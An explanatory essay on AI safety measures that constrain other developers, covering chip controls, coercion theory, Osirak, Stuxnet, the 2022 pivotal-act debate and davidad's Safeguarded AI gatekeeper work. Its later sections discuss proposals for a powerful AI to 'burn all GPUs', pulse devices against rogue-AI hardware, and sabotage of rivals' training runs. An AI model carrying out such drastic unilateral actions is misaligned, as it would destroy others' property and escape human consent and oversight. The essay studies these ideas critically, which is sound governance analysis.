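# When protective AI measures constrain other developers: chip controls, access cutoffs and sabotage

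## What separates defence from prevention, and the cases before 2022

Some measures meant to protect people from dangerous AI also limit what other AI developers can do. A government that restricts exports of advanced chips slows the foreign laboratories that wanted to buy them. A company that closes a customer's account may be stopping misuse or hindering a rival, and outsiders often cannot tell which. More drastic proposals include chips that slow down when a licence expires and cyber operations against another country's computers. Supporters tend to describe all of these measures as defensive. Arguments about what counts as defensive are much older than AI and come mostly from philosophy, nuclear strategy and the law of self-defence.

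### Why outsiders can limit frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Developers produce these models through training runs, computations that adjust the numbers that make up a model (its weights) until it performs well. A frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so developers group them in large clusters with very fast connections.

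This makes compute, the computing power that trains or runs AI models, unlike the other ingredients of AI. Ideas spread through papers and people, and data can be copied almost for free. A chip has a physical location, a seller and a buyer, and a building with tens of thousands of chips uses enough electricity to be hard to hide.

Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of those that developers outside China buy, though Google and some others design their own. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Many developers own no chips and rent them from a handful of cloud companies. A larger number build their products on someone else's model, which they reach over the internet and can lose access to overnight. Each of these dependencies gives someone outside the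 developer a chance to cut off something it needs.

An outsider's control weakens once training ends, because the model is then a file that anyone with a copy can run on far fewer chips than training took. Better methods also keep lowering the compute needed for a given result. Outside control is therefore strongest before and during training, when there is the least evidence about what the finished model will do. People who fear a dangerous model have a reason to act early, but early action is hard to defend as self-defence.

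### Hardening, monitoring, withholding, disabling

Hardening means making one's own or shared systems harder to harm, without limiting what others may build. For example, a developer might encrypt its model weights and let only a few employees access them. Monitoring means gathering information about who holds compute and what they do with it, for example by requiring cloud companies to report any customer who starts a very large training run. Withholding means refusing to supply something one controls, as when a government denies a licence to export chips to a foreign laboratory. Disabling means stopping or degrading something another party already has, for example by using malicious code to corrupt a rival's training run.

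These categories sometimes overlap. Monitoring does not stop anyone by itself, but a government can use it to identify whom to cut off. Under offline licensing, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid, renewable licence. Declining to renew formally counts as withholding a licence, but "disabling" seems the better word because it slows a chip the buyer has already paid for and installed.

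### Coercion and the baseline

Coercion means using a threat, or control over something a party depends on, to make it do what it would not choose. Whether a refusal to sell chips fits that description is harder to decide than it looks. The reason goes back to an essay that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the summary that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, Nozick held that one party, P, coerces another, Q, if and only if six conditions hold:

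1. P aims to keep Q from choosing some action.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, P will answer the action with a consequence that makes it less desirable to Q than abstaining.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q abstains.
6. Part of Q's reason for abstaining is to make the consequence less likely.

The third condition raises a difficulty, because a salesman who will hand over a holiday only for payment makes a proposal with the same logical form as a robber's. The difference is that a robber's victim who keeps her purse ends up worse off than she would normally be, while a customer who keeps his money merely goes without a free holiday, as people normally do. Nozick called the point of comparison the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Philosophers now call it the baseline, and whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer depends on it.

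Suppose a supplier tells a laboratory that it will sell no more chips unless the laboratory keeps its training runs below a certain size. The same demand can be a threat or a conditional offer, depending on what is normal between suppliers and buyers. It is a threat if suppliers normally fill any paid order, because a laboratory that refuses ends up worse off than normal, but it is a conditional offer if suppliers normally have no obligation to sell.

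"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and the two can differ. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and "threat" is surely the right verdict. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick's rule was to use whichever one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide in every case, but then a utility that cuts off a customer for not paying has coerced him, since he would rather have the electricity free. The same problem arises with chips, because a laboratory will nearly always prefer the baseline on which it keeps receiving them, so its preference does little to settle which baseline is right.

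Alan Wertheimer's test for coercion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the standard starting point, explicitly relies on moral judgments. The proposal must threaten to leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, usually by violating its rights, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in. On this test, a laboratory has a weak complaint if a supplier turns it away when they have no contract, but a much stronger one if it has paid for chips and then finds them locked.

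David Zimmerman adds a case that applies to the chip trade. An employer offers a destitute man on an island work for very low pay. This seems to be a genuine offer because it improves the man's position. But if he is destitute only because the employer stops him from building a boat, Zimmerman would call the offer coercive, since the fair comparison is with the life he could have had without the interference. A state that declines to sell its own chips is like an employer with a poor job to offer. If it also presses other countries not to sell chipmaking machines, it starts to act like the employer who blocks the boat, by interfering with others' ability to make their own chips.

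Harry Frankfurt thought the normal course of events too unstable to serve as a baseline. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, gives his counterexample: a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline" instead, which is roughly how the recipient would have fared without the proposer's contribution. By this test, a plain refusal to sell chips is clearly not a threat, because without the supplier there would have been no chips. The test is less help with a chip that carries a lock, because the result depends on whether one subtracts only the lock, which leaves a working chip, or the supplier altogether, which leaves no chip.

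Nozick's account also leaves out direct force. It covers threats, which work through the target's will, but not a saboteur who wrecks a training run without altering anybody's choice. Some theorists object to this restriction because prisons use both walls and penalties for escape to hold people, and the two serve the same purpose. The objection has weight for AI, where a government might threaten to slow a rival's chips and then do so. Still, the narrow usage distinguishes between putting pressure on someone's choice and taking the choice away.

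A measure can be coercive without being wrong. John Stuart Mill held that society may interfere with a person's liberty only for self-protection, and Immanuel Kant defended legal coercion as a way to stop people from obstructing the freedom of others. A state could use either argument to justify stopping a reckless AI project, but neither includes a standard for how sure the state must be that the project is reckless.

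### Deterrence and compellence

Strategists ask the more practical question of which threats work. In *Coercion Theory*, Biddle (2020) traces the modern study of coercion to *Arms and Influence*, a 1966 book by the economist Thomas Schelling. In its chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling divides coercive threats into deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from starting something, and compellence, his term for threats that aim to make an opponent act.

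His illustration is a pair of cars. A driver who parks across the road deters, leaving the other driver to decide whether to crash. A driver who wants to compel the parked car to move has to build up so much speed that only the other driver can prevent the collision. The deterrer prepares and then waits, ideally forever. The party that compels has to act first, set a deadline and make clear how much compliance is enough, because "go back" raises the question of how far, while "stop where you are" needs little explanation.

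Any coercive threat also needs an assurance that compliance will end the danger, because otherwise the target gains nothing by giving way. With deterrence, the target sees this confirmed each day that it refrains from acting and is left alone. With compellence, it has to believe that a first concession will not bring a second demand. For the same reason, Schelling argued, the compelling party must choose an action that it can stop or reverse. Refusing to renew a licence meets this condition, because the supplier can still renew it once the target complies, whereas destroying a cluster does not.

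A threat against something the opponent is already doing is much like compellence, because the opponent has to change course to comply. AI developers able to train frontier models are rarely idle. A warning against building a cluster above a certain size may deter if it is issued before anyone builds one, but once the cluster is running, the same warning is a demand to stop. That demand is harder to make because it needs a deadline, assurances and a clear statement of how much must stop.

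Schelling thought cutting off supplies was a quiet and effective way to apply pressure. He observed that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force when they can turn off the water and electricity. In June 1945, when French forces were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The army depended completely on American supplies, and the message worked. Schelling called this pressure "nonhostile" because he judged it unlikely to provoke a military response. But on Wertheimer's test, a tenant with a valid lease would be right to call a water cutoff hostile.

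Withholding goods can therefore be both mild and coercive. How mild it is depends on how slowly the damage builds up, and whether it coerces depends on what the supplier demands and how badly the target needs the goods.

### Why a defensive step can look like an attack

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains how states that want only to be safe can frighten each other. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without worrying anyone except a burglar, but states have fewer measures of that sort.

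Britain's navy is the main example. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that strong could also raid coasts, stop trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers Grey half right. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the Germans knew that Britain could threaten their colonies and trade in any quarrel, so the British fleet gave Britain a means of coercing Germany whether or not Britain intended it.

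Control over the chip supply can threaten other countries even when it is meant as protection. A government may hold it only to keep dangerous projects in check, but its rivals see that it could cut off chips to their whole AI industry, and they have to plan for the next government as well as the present one. Hardening one's own systems comes closest to pure defence, though some of the tools for it can also be used to attack. An AI system that finds flaws in software lets its owner repair them, but also lets the owner break into the systems of anyone who hasn't repaired the same flaws.

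The security dilemma is less severe when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive equipment from offensive. It also depends on what a state stands to lose if it holds back and others do not. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for an aggressor to show itself. Austria had strong neighbours and could not wait, and its chancellor Metternich claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states. The early American argument over the hydrogen bomb was also about the risk of holding back. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

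Much of the disagreement about preventive measures in AI comes down to this point, and people who agree on every moral principle may still recommend opposite policies because of it. Somebody who expects the first very powerful system to settle everything within weeks is in Austria's position, while somebody who expects slow progress, with warnings and time to respond, can be patient, as Britain was.

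Officials can also make the dilemma worse by how they frame it. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, or if both did, but not if neither did, and it concluded in favour of building.

### Pre-emption and prevention in law

Pre-emption means acting against an attack believed to be imminent, while prevention means acting against a capability that might become a threat later. International law allows some pre-emption but almost no prevention.

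The classic test for self-defence comes from a dispute over a small steamboat, the *Caroline*. In 1837 American sympathisers were using it to carry men and supplies to rebels against British rule in Upper Canada. On the night of 29 December a force from the Canadian side crossed the border, drove off the crew, set the boat on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. Britain called this self-defence. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied in a letter that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation", and that its force had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Lawyers take his letter to require that force be necessary, because an attack is imminent and peaceful means will not work, and proportionate to the threat. Britain accepted the test, and the Nuremberg Tribunal used Webster's words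 in judging Germany's invasion of Norway and Denmark.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 sets the modern rules. Article 2(4) forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves the inherent right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures, and requires states to report their defensive measures to the Council. Some lawyers read those words strictly and conclude that no state may strike first. Others hold that Article 51 left the older customary right intact, including the right to meet an imminent attack under the *Caroline* test.

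Article 41 of the UN Charter lists the interruption of economic relations and communications among the measures "not involving the use of armed force" that the Security Council may order. Article 42 lists blockade among operations by air, sea or land forces. In the Charter's terms, then, refusing to sell chips is not armed force, though it may still be coercive or break a trade agreement or contract.

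Some states and scholars want a wider right of self-defence in cases involving weapons of mass destruction. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), the military lawyer Terry D. Gill lists the factors they would consider instead of strict imminence: a record of hostility, the capability to attack within the reasonably foreseeable future, and whether this is the "last window of opportunity" to stop the attack. He rejects dropping timing altogether, because that would make self-defence nearly the same as preventive war. Even on a generous reading of the right, he would require persuasive evidence that the opponent can launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future, that it has taken concrete steps towards one, and that no other option would prevent it.

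### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel argued that Iraq meant to use it for nuclear weapons aimed at Israel, and invoked its right of self-defence. It also argued that a later strike would be far worse, because bombing the reactor once it was running could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

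Twelve days after the raid, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favour. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and considered Iraq entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under international safeguards.

The *Caroline* test explains the result. Iraq had no bomb and was not about to attack with one. Israel struck at a capability that Iraq was still several steps from acquiring. The argument about the last window was right that waiting had a real drawback, but it concerned the last convenient moment to destroy a reactor, which could come years before the last moment to stop an attack. Similar reasoning reappears in two ideas from the AI debate. One is a pivotal act, a single large action that would stop anyone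 from building AI that destroys humanity. The other is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

Later practice has not changed the judgment on Osirak. Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria drew little protest, but both governments kept quiet about it, and the Lieber Institute article points out that silence does not create a new legal rule. The article also accepts that a few unlawful uses of force have met with some tolerance, such as the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, where negotiation was very unlikely to succeed and the force used was no more than the emergency required.

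The Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 revived the argument. Just Security records that the United States, France and Germany were among the states that reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence, but within hours the lawyer Marko Milanovic had judged the Israeli operation almost certainly illegal. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, applied the more permissive last-window theory and still found against Israel. The theory requires proof that Iran's leaders had irrevocably committed themselves to a nuclear attack and that no later chance to stop it remained, and nobody had produced evidence of such a commitment. It would be very hard to prove a similar commitment from a training run, because a developer may not know what its model will be able to do, let alone have decided to attack anyone with it.

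The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid on Osirak led Iraq to replace a drifting nuclear programme, which might or might not have produced a weapon, with a secret, determined effort to build one. If she is right, the strike delayed work at one site but worsened the threat it was meant to remove.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of using code to disable a strategic programme. It reached the industrial controllers at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, where centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate out the kind that reactors and bombs need. The worm made centrifuges fail by interfering with their speed while the operators saw normal readings. Press investigations have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

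The usual estimate of the damage comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that follows nuclear programmes. In December 2010 it suggested that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. It inferred this from international inspectors' reports that Iran took about that many machines out of service in late 2009 or early 2010. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that estimates inside the Obama administration put the delay at eighteen months to two years, and that some experts in and out of government doubted them.

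The claim that Stuxnet set Iran back two years deserves less confidence than it often gets. Iran's centrifuges were an old and fragile design that often broke without sabotage, and inspectors could count missing machines but not establish why each had gone. Iran also replaced its losses fairly quickly. In a 2013 *RUSI Journal* article, Ivanka Barzashka used the inspectors' figures to argue that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the period when Stuxnet was supposedly wrecking it, and that the worm may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix. Defenders of the operation can reply that capacity would have grown faster without it, but nobody can observe that alternative, so the dispute is unlikely to end.

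Stuxnet was not coercion in Nozick's sense, and it was poorly suited to compellence, because its makers issued no demand and offered no assurance. While the operation stayed secret, Iran could not have complied anyway, because it did not know it was under attack. The worm also spread to many thousands of computers that had nothing to do with Natanz. An operation against a training run could likewise be secret and spread to unrelated computers. Secrecy would help it succeed, but would leave the target no way to end the attack by changing its behaviour.

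### Five questions for AI measures

The following five questions are this reference's own, based on the ideas and cases above rather than taken from a treaty or single author. A measure may do well on one question and badly on another.

1. Does the measure act on one's own assets or another's? A developer that guards its own weights has touched nobody else's property. Withholding also begins with something the supplier controls, but a supplier that keeps a hold on chips after selling them is acting on the buyer's.

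2. Did the target consent? A laboratory may agree to inspection or accept a licence condition with open eyes. Its agreement counts for less if the party asking for it has closed off every other source of supply, as with the employer and the boats.

3. Does the measure answer a specific act or a future capability? Cutting off a customer who used a model to break into a hospital answers an act. Stopping a training run because of what the model might be able to do answers a capability, and there the person who wants to intervene needs the evidence that Israel lacked in 1981.

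4. Who can trigger it, and can it be undone? One official acting alone in an afternoon poses a different danger from several governments that must agree. A mistaken refusal to renew a licence can end with an apology and a new licence, at some cost in lost time. A mistaken act of sabotage may destroy equipment or start a conflict.

5. Does the party that triggers it gain as a competitor? A gain does not prove bad faith, and Grey may have believed every word he told the king. But a company that shuts out a rival on grounds of safety, or a state that slows another's laboratories while its own press ahead, is judging its own case. The Security Council's request that Israel open its own nuclear facilities to safeguards raised the same difficulty, and a developer that will not accept the limits it imposes on others should expect to hear it too.

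## 2022–2023: the argument over using safe AI to stop other projects

In 2022 a small group of AI safety researchers argued, mostly on the online forum LessWrong, about what the first laboratory to build a safe and very powerful AI should do with it. Some thought the laboratory would have to stop every other project in the world. This would be purely preventive, since the other projects would not yet have harmed anyone.

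### Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act

The best-known version of the argument is in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI is aligned if it reliably does what its makers intend. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), a reply by the safety researcher Andrew Critch, quotes the essay's main passages.

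If a careful laboratory builds an aligned AGI, other laboratories will still go on building systems that may not be aligned. In Yudkowsky's example, Facebook's AI research group might destroy the world six months later, or an open-source project might do so a year later if somebody stopped Facebook. The careful laboratory therefore has to use its head start to stop all the others.

Yudkowsky argued that no modest use of AI would stop other projects. A language model that argued well about everything on Twitter might improve public debate, but Facebook would carry on with its own AI work. Stopping every developer would take a very powerful AI, so weakness could not be what made it safe. If a weak, safe act were enough, people could carry it out today without waiting for AGI. He concluded that the laboratory would need a system that could do things its own staff could never work out, and would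 have to trust that system with a drastic task. His example was to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train most AI models.

The phrase stood for any sufficiently powerful act. Yudkowsky later explained, in the comments under Critch's post, that he had chosen it to be frank about how frightening such acts are. Taken literally, it would mean disabling chips worldwide, and most of the people who lost them would have had no part in frontier AI. It would not be coercion in Schelling's sense, because a laboratory would lose its chips even if it gave up AI research.

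Yudkowsky first asks for an act that keeps other AGIs from destroying the world, but three sentences later he is discussing an act that keeps other AGIs from existing. These goals differ, because a dangerous AI might exist and still fail to do catastrophic damage if everything it could attack were well enough protected. Yudkowsky presumably thinks no such protection would hold against a superhuman attacker, which would make the two goals the same in practice. Someone more hopeful about defence could accept the rest of his argument and conclude that the careful laboratory should use its head start to make likely targets harder to attack.

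### Critch's two replies

Critch had written against pivotal acts earlier in 2022 because he kept meeting people who favoured them. He agreed that one careless project could cause a catastrophe and that humanity needed to change course, but he opposed a single laboratory planning to make that change for everybody.

Critch argued that the plan does harm before anyone carries it out. If rivals learn that a laboratory means to burn the world's GPUs, they will fear that it may destroy the world by mistake, and they will hurry to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. The laboratory also has to hire people who are willing to break property laws and cross borders. Its chief executive would have reason to worry that such staff might take a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company for what they believed was the greater good. The rivals' response is the security dilemma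 that Jervis described, except that they would be right about what the laboratory intended.

Critch also replied that a "pivotal outcome", a change in the world large enough to make it safe, does not have to be brought about by a single institution. It could come from a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each do a part. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices stands ready to shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI, using electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. The system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, and a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the devices in different jurisdictions. Critch thought the process would be safer because it would change the world piece by piece, and easier because it would not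 repeatedly raise alarm about people who want to transform the world on their own, though he did not predict that it would succeed.

Spreading the work among many governments settles who acts, but it does not reduce the harm to someone whose computer is destroyed by an electromagnetic pulse, even if forty governments approved the device. It does secure more consent. A state that installs such devices on its own territory has agreed to them and can hold a vote, hear complaints and remove them, though the people who run the computers may not have agreed.

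### The rejoinders

Yudkowsky answered that the immune system sounded mild only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter, an engineer, suspected that the devices would amount to small missiles, and wondered whether the system would fire one into China or Russia on suspicion of a rogue AI there. A third commenter doubted that anyone could build a good detector. An imprecise one would shut down harmless machines or miss dangerous ones, depending on how readily it fired. A precise one would probably need constant updates to recognise new kinds of AI, and a rogue AI could attack the people who wrote the updates.

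Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, welcomed pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. He distinguished between a project that is unlikely to cause a disaster and one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. A laboratory that waits for committees is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but waiting doesn't make a disaster less likely overall if a less careful rival overtakes it. He thought that even someone who saw only a 10 per cent chance that humanity would need a pivotal act should want people to have planned one carefully. His main opponent in the thread put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2 to 5 per cent. Bensinger thought that, if the future was saved, the chance that a pivotal process would be how it happened was about the same.

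The two differed mainly over how AGI would arrive. Bensinger saw it as an invention that would not work until one day it did, and would then change everything quickly. His opponent expected many small changes to add up, and suspected that Bensinger's group was inclined by temperament to find sudden change plausible and then collected arguments for it. Whether each side favored acting early or waiting depended on how much warning it expected, as it had for Austria and Britain after Napoleon.

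Another commenter thought the laboratory's intentions hardly mattered, because an aligned AGI would talk its owners out of a pivotal act if a shared process were better. This argument gives rivals little reassurance, because they have to decide how fast to race years before the AGI exists and cannot check that it will give good advice.

The most damaging criticism was that Critch had left open whether such an act is needed. He had asked readers to assume that the immune system would make the world safe, and one critic replied that this was the point in dispute. The advantages of a shared process don't matter if no such process can bring about a safe outcome. Critch hoped that laboratories would show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who would then help to regulate them. Sceptics pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses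 more dangerous to study them, even though it had alarmed many people.

The charge is fair, since somebody who believes the alternative is extinction will accept all the costs Critch listed. But factories would replace burnt GPUs, so the laboratory would also have to control chipmaking indefinitely and hold off every government whose property it had destroyed. That would make it something close to a world government. Critch's critics had done no more to show that one laboratory could manage this safely than he had to show that many institutions could agree.

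### The Open Agency Architecture

In December 2022 the computer scientist David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in which he tried to design a system that many parties could direct together. It was meant to "ethically end the acute risk period", the time during which some project could cause a global catastrophe with AI, without causing a catastrophe itself. He hoped to do this without first solving the whole problem of teaching human values to a machine. The architecture's name came from Eric Drexler, whose later idea of coercive cooperation is part of the debate about limiting AI by agreement.

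The design separates learning about the world, planning and acting, which a typical AI model does together. AI assistants would help scientists write a formal model of the world, which people would review much as programmers review code. Kolly and Segerie compare this model to a mixture of Google Earth and several video games in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanation that Dalrymple proofread. The model would contain many competing theories, because scientists often cannot tell which is right or even how likely each one is.

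The people with a stake in the outcome would then negotiate constraints, which would be far simpler than a full account of what people value. Dalrymple compared this to protecting an audience's hearing, which someone who knows nothing about music can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. He hoped to express most constraints as boundaries that the system must not cross, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. Violence and pandemics cross that boundary, but cancer arises inside it, so the system would probably have to leave cancer alone.

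Next, a planning system would search for a policy, meaning a rule that determines what to do in each situation, and a separate program would check it. Write K for the set of world models, π for the policy and ε for the highest acceptable risk. The policy passes only if, for every model m in K,

P_m(harm | π) ≤ ε.

The chance of harm when the system follows policy π must stay below the limit in every model. If the risk of a disaster is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 3 per cent in four models and the limit is 1 per cent, the policy fails, even if few scientists believe the fourth model. Powerful AI would help to find the proof, but nobody would have to trust it, because a simple and reliable program can check the proof.

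Several policies might pass, so a "bargaining solver" would calculate how good each one is for each stakeholder and choose one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. The stakeholders would then compare that policy with deploying nothing and decide whether to go ahead, perhaps by a weighted majority vote.

Finally, the policy would run for a limited time. The training would reward the system for finishing and shutting down, and penalise it for continuing past the deadline. This would give its owners a set time for shutdown, but no way to shut it down on demand. Kolly and Segerie mention a limit of a week for the main policy and a minute for the small agents that carry out its tasks, while Dalrymple wrote that the founding coalition might choose some number of decades. The length matters because outsiders can wait out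 a mistake that lasts a week, whereas a system that shapes the world for decades is more like a constitution.

The technical obstacles were large. Dalrymple thought the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, but a reviewer of the plan found this very implausible. The networks that verification methods could handle had grown from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022, but for systems that learn to act, the methods still worked only in simple environments. The plan also relied on a mathematics of uncertainty so new that one of its inventors estimated that three people in the world fully understood it.

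### Where coercion could enter

Most of the constraints are prohibitions, which a system could satisfy by doing nothing. Kolly and Segerie explain that the system has to act to end the acute risk period, so some of the negotiated goals would describe the "pivotal process" that the stakeholders want it to carry out. Their examples range from a very persuasive chatbot to "nanobots everywhere". In the comments on his draft, Dalrymple called the system he had in mind an "anti-AGI defensive" AI. If the process consists of stopping other people's AGI projects, the coalition's system would do to outsiders what Yudkowsky's laboratory would have done, although the stakeholders would have negotiated its goals.

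The bargaining stage does not protect anyone who is absent from it. For example, three developers, A, B and C, might be affected by the choice between two acceptable policies. The first is worth 6 each to A and B and 5 to C. The second is worth 7 each to A and B but 0 to C, because it shuts C down. If all three bargain, both policies are Pareto-optimal and C can argue for the first. If only A and B bargain, the second is better for both of them, so a correct solver has to choose it even though C never consented. Taking part may not be enough either, because a weighted majority can outvote a small developer.

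Dalrymple told Kolly and Segerie that any attempt to impose the architecture would have to include a serious account of who gets strong bargaining power, and he suggested citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. Kolly and Segerie list countries, religions, companies and future generations among the candidates but do not claim to know how to weigh them. The plan was meant to restrain AI developers, but they observe that it would first need the major laboratories to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year, and perhaps longer, while the coalition finished its work.

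Two specifications show how far apart the possible goals are. The first is "keep this power grid within safe limits". Engineers would model the generators, lines and demand, and define the limits, such as keeping the grid's frequency within half a hertz of its target. A proof would then establish that the controller meets those limits with very high probability in every model of the grid. This is hardening, because the operator owns the equipment, wants the protection and can return to its old controller.

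The other specification is "ensure that no other cluster trains a model above a set size". It can also be stated precisely, as a limit on the probability that any cluster outside the coalition completes such a run within ten years. The world model would need to cover chip factories, governments and people who try to cheat, so a proof would be far harder to find, though not impossible in principle. A policy could meet the specification by inspecting data centres, cutting off supplies, using limits built into the chips or wrecking the clusters. The checker would accept any of these methods that the stakeholders had not ruled out with an added constraint.

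The boundary constraints could prevent the system from stopping other AI projects. If the system must respect the boundary of a company's data centre, it may not break in and switch the data centre off. The negotiators would then have to make an exception for AI developers or find a process that leaves their property alone. An outsider would learn more about the plan from whether they made that exception than from any proof, because a proof shows that a system meets a specification, not that anyone had the right to choose that specification.

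Even in the power grid example, the two specifications can overlap. A controller might keep the frequency stable by disconnecting a large data centre during a shortage. That is ordinary grid management if the data centre's contract allows it and the controller treats other large users the same way. If the operator adds a rule to always disconnect AI clusters first, it has begun to include the second specification in the first.

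### From gatekeepers to secure software

Dalrymple took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, and later marked his 2022 draft as largely outdated. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of his ARIA programme, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would predict the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. The programme would test gatekeepers on practical problems such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and running clinical trials. If a checker could not verify the main controller's next steps, a more cautious backup would take over.

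The thesis proposed that the acute risk period could end with the leading AI powers agreeing to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, rather than with a coalition's system carrying out a pivotal process. Dalrymple used game theory to explain why they had not already agreed to this. In his model, people believed that such systems would take about 30 years to develop and would deliver 3 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Given those beliefs, the players are in deadlock, and cooperation is not even desirable. He hoped that a successful programme would change the beliefs to about 13 years and 6 per cent. The game would then become a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the others do. Each could also check proofs about the others' systems, which would help with any remaining doubt about whether they were cooperating.

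In this version the players limit themselves, so the objection about consent is much weaker. It still applies to anyone who declines to join, and a stag hunt fails if one capable player doesn't cooperate. Dalrymple expected the same technology to help defend humanity against rogue AIs, mainly by making civilisation more resilient.

Dalrymple suggested that a specification might limit the probability of harm, defined as an injury that somebody would have escaped if the AI had done nothing. Nozick and Frankfurt argued over baselines of this kind. Measured against an AI that does nothing, a developer whose cluster the system shuts down has lost something. A system that must stop other clusters can therefore pass this kind of harm test only if its specification doesn't count such losses as harms. Dalrymple warned that a recipe for making AI obey arbitrary specifications carries a substantial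 risk that the specifications will neglect some of the people they affect. To reduce that risk, he included a strand of research on collective decisions.

The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had planned to pay one team to train specialised AI for the gatekeeper, but ordinary commercial models now seemed likely to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and put more effort into the mathematical tools. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

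In a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, gives another reason for the change besides the speed of AI progress. An international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. ARIA therefore shifted £18 million of planned funding from AI training to the tools, and chose cybersecurity as the first field of application. The programme bases its hopes partly on HACMS, an American military project that protected vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, with formally verified software that withstood expert attackers' attempts to break in. Writing the proofs for such software by hand becomes very laborious as systems grow, and Ammann expects AI to do most of that work.

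She treats the legitimacy of specifications as a separate problem that proofs do not help solve. As machines do more of the checking, more depends on the specifications and assumptions that people supply, so the programme funds research on how affected groups can deliberate about acceptable risks.

A verified firewall covers only its owner's systems and doesn't stop anyone else from training AI. By the standards of the 2022 debate this is a retreat, because the programme no longer depends on a plan to get every dangerous project to stop. It is also the first version of the idea that doesn't need rivals' permission and gives them little to fear.

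### Could hardening alone be enough?

Whether that retreat is wise depends on how the acute risk period would end, a step Yudkowsky passed over quickly. It could end because nobody runs a dangerous AI any more, or because a dangerous AI can no longer do catastrophic damage.

Supporters of hardening can point out that a proof does not become weaker as attackers become more intelligent. If it covers every possible input and its assumptions hold, even a superhuman hacker cannot find an input that breaks the system. The engineer who criticised Critch's pulse devices said from experience that designers can already make some machines extremely hard to attack by giving them fixed software, very few inputs and several computers that must agree. Hardening also does not require anyone to judge which project is dangerous, a problem that defeats most preventive plans. It can proceed one water plant at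 a time, and each plant is worth protecting even if the rest of the effort fails.

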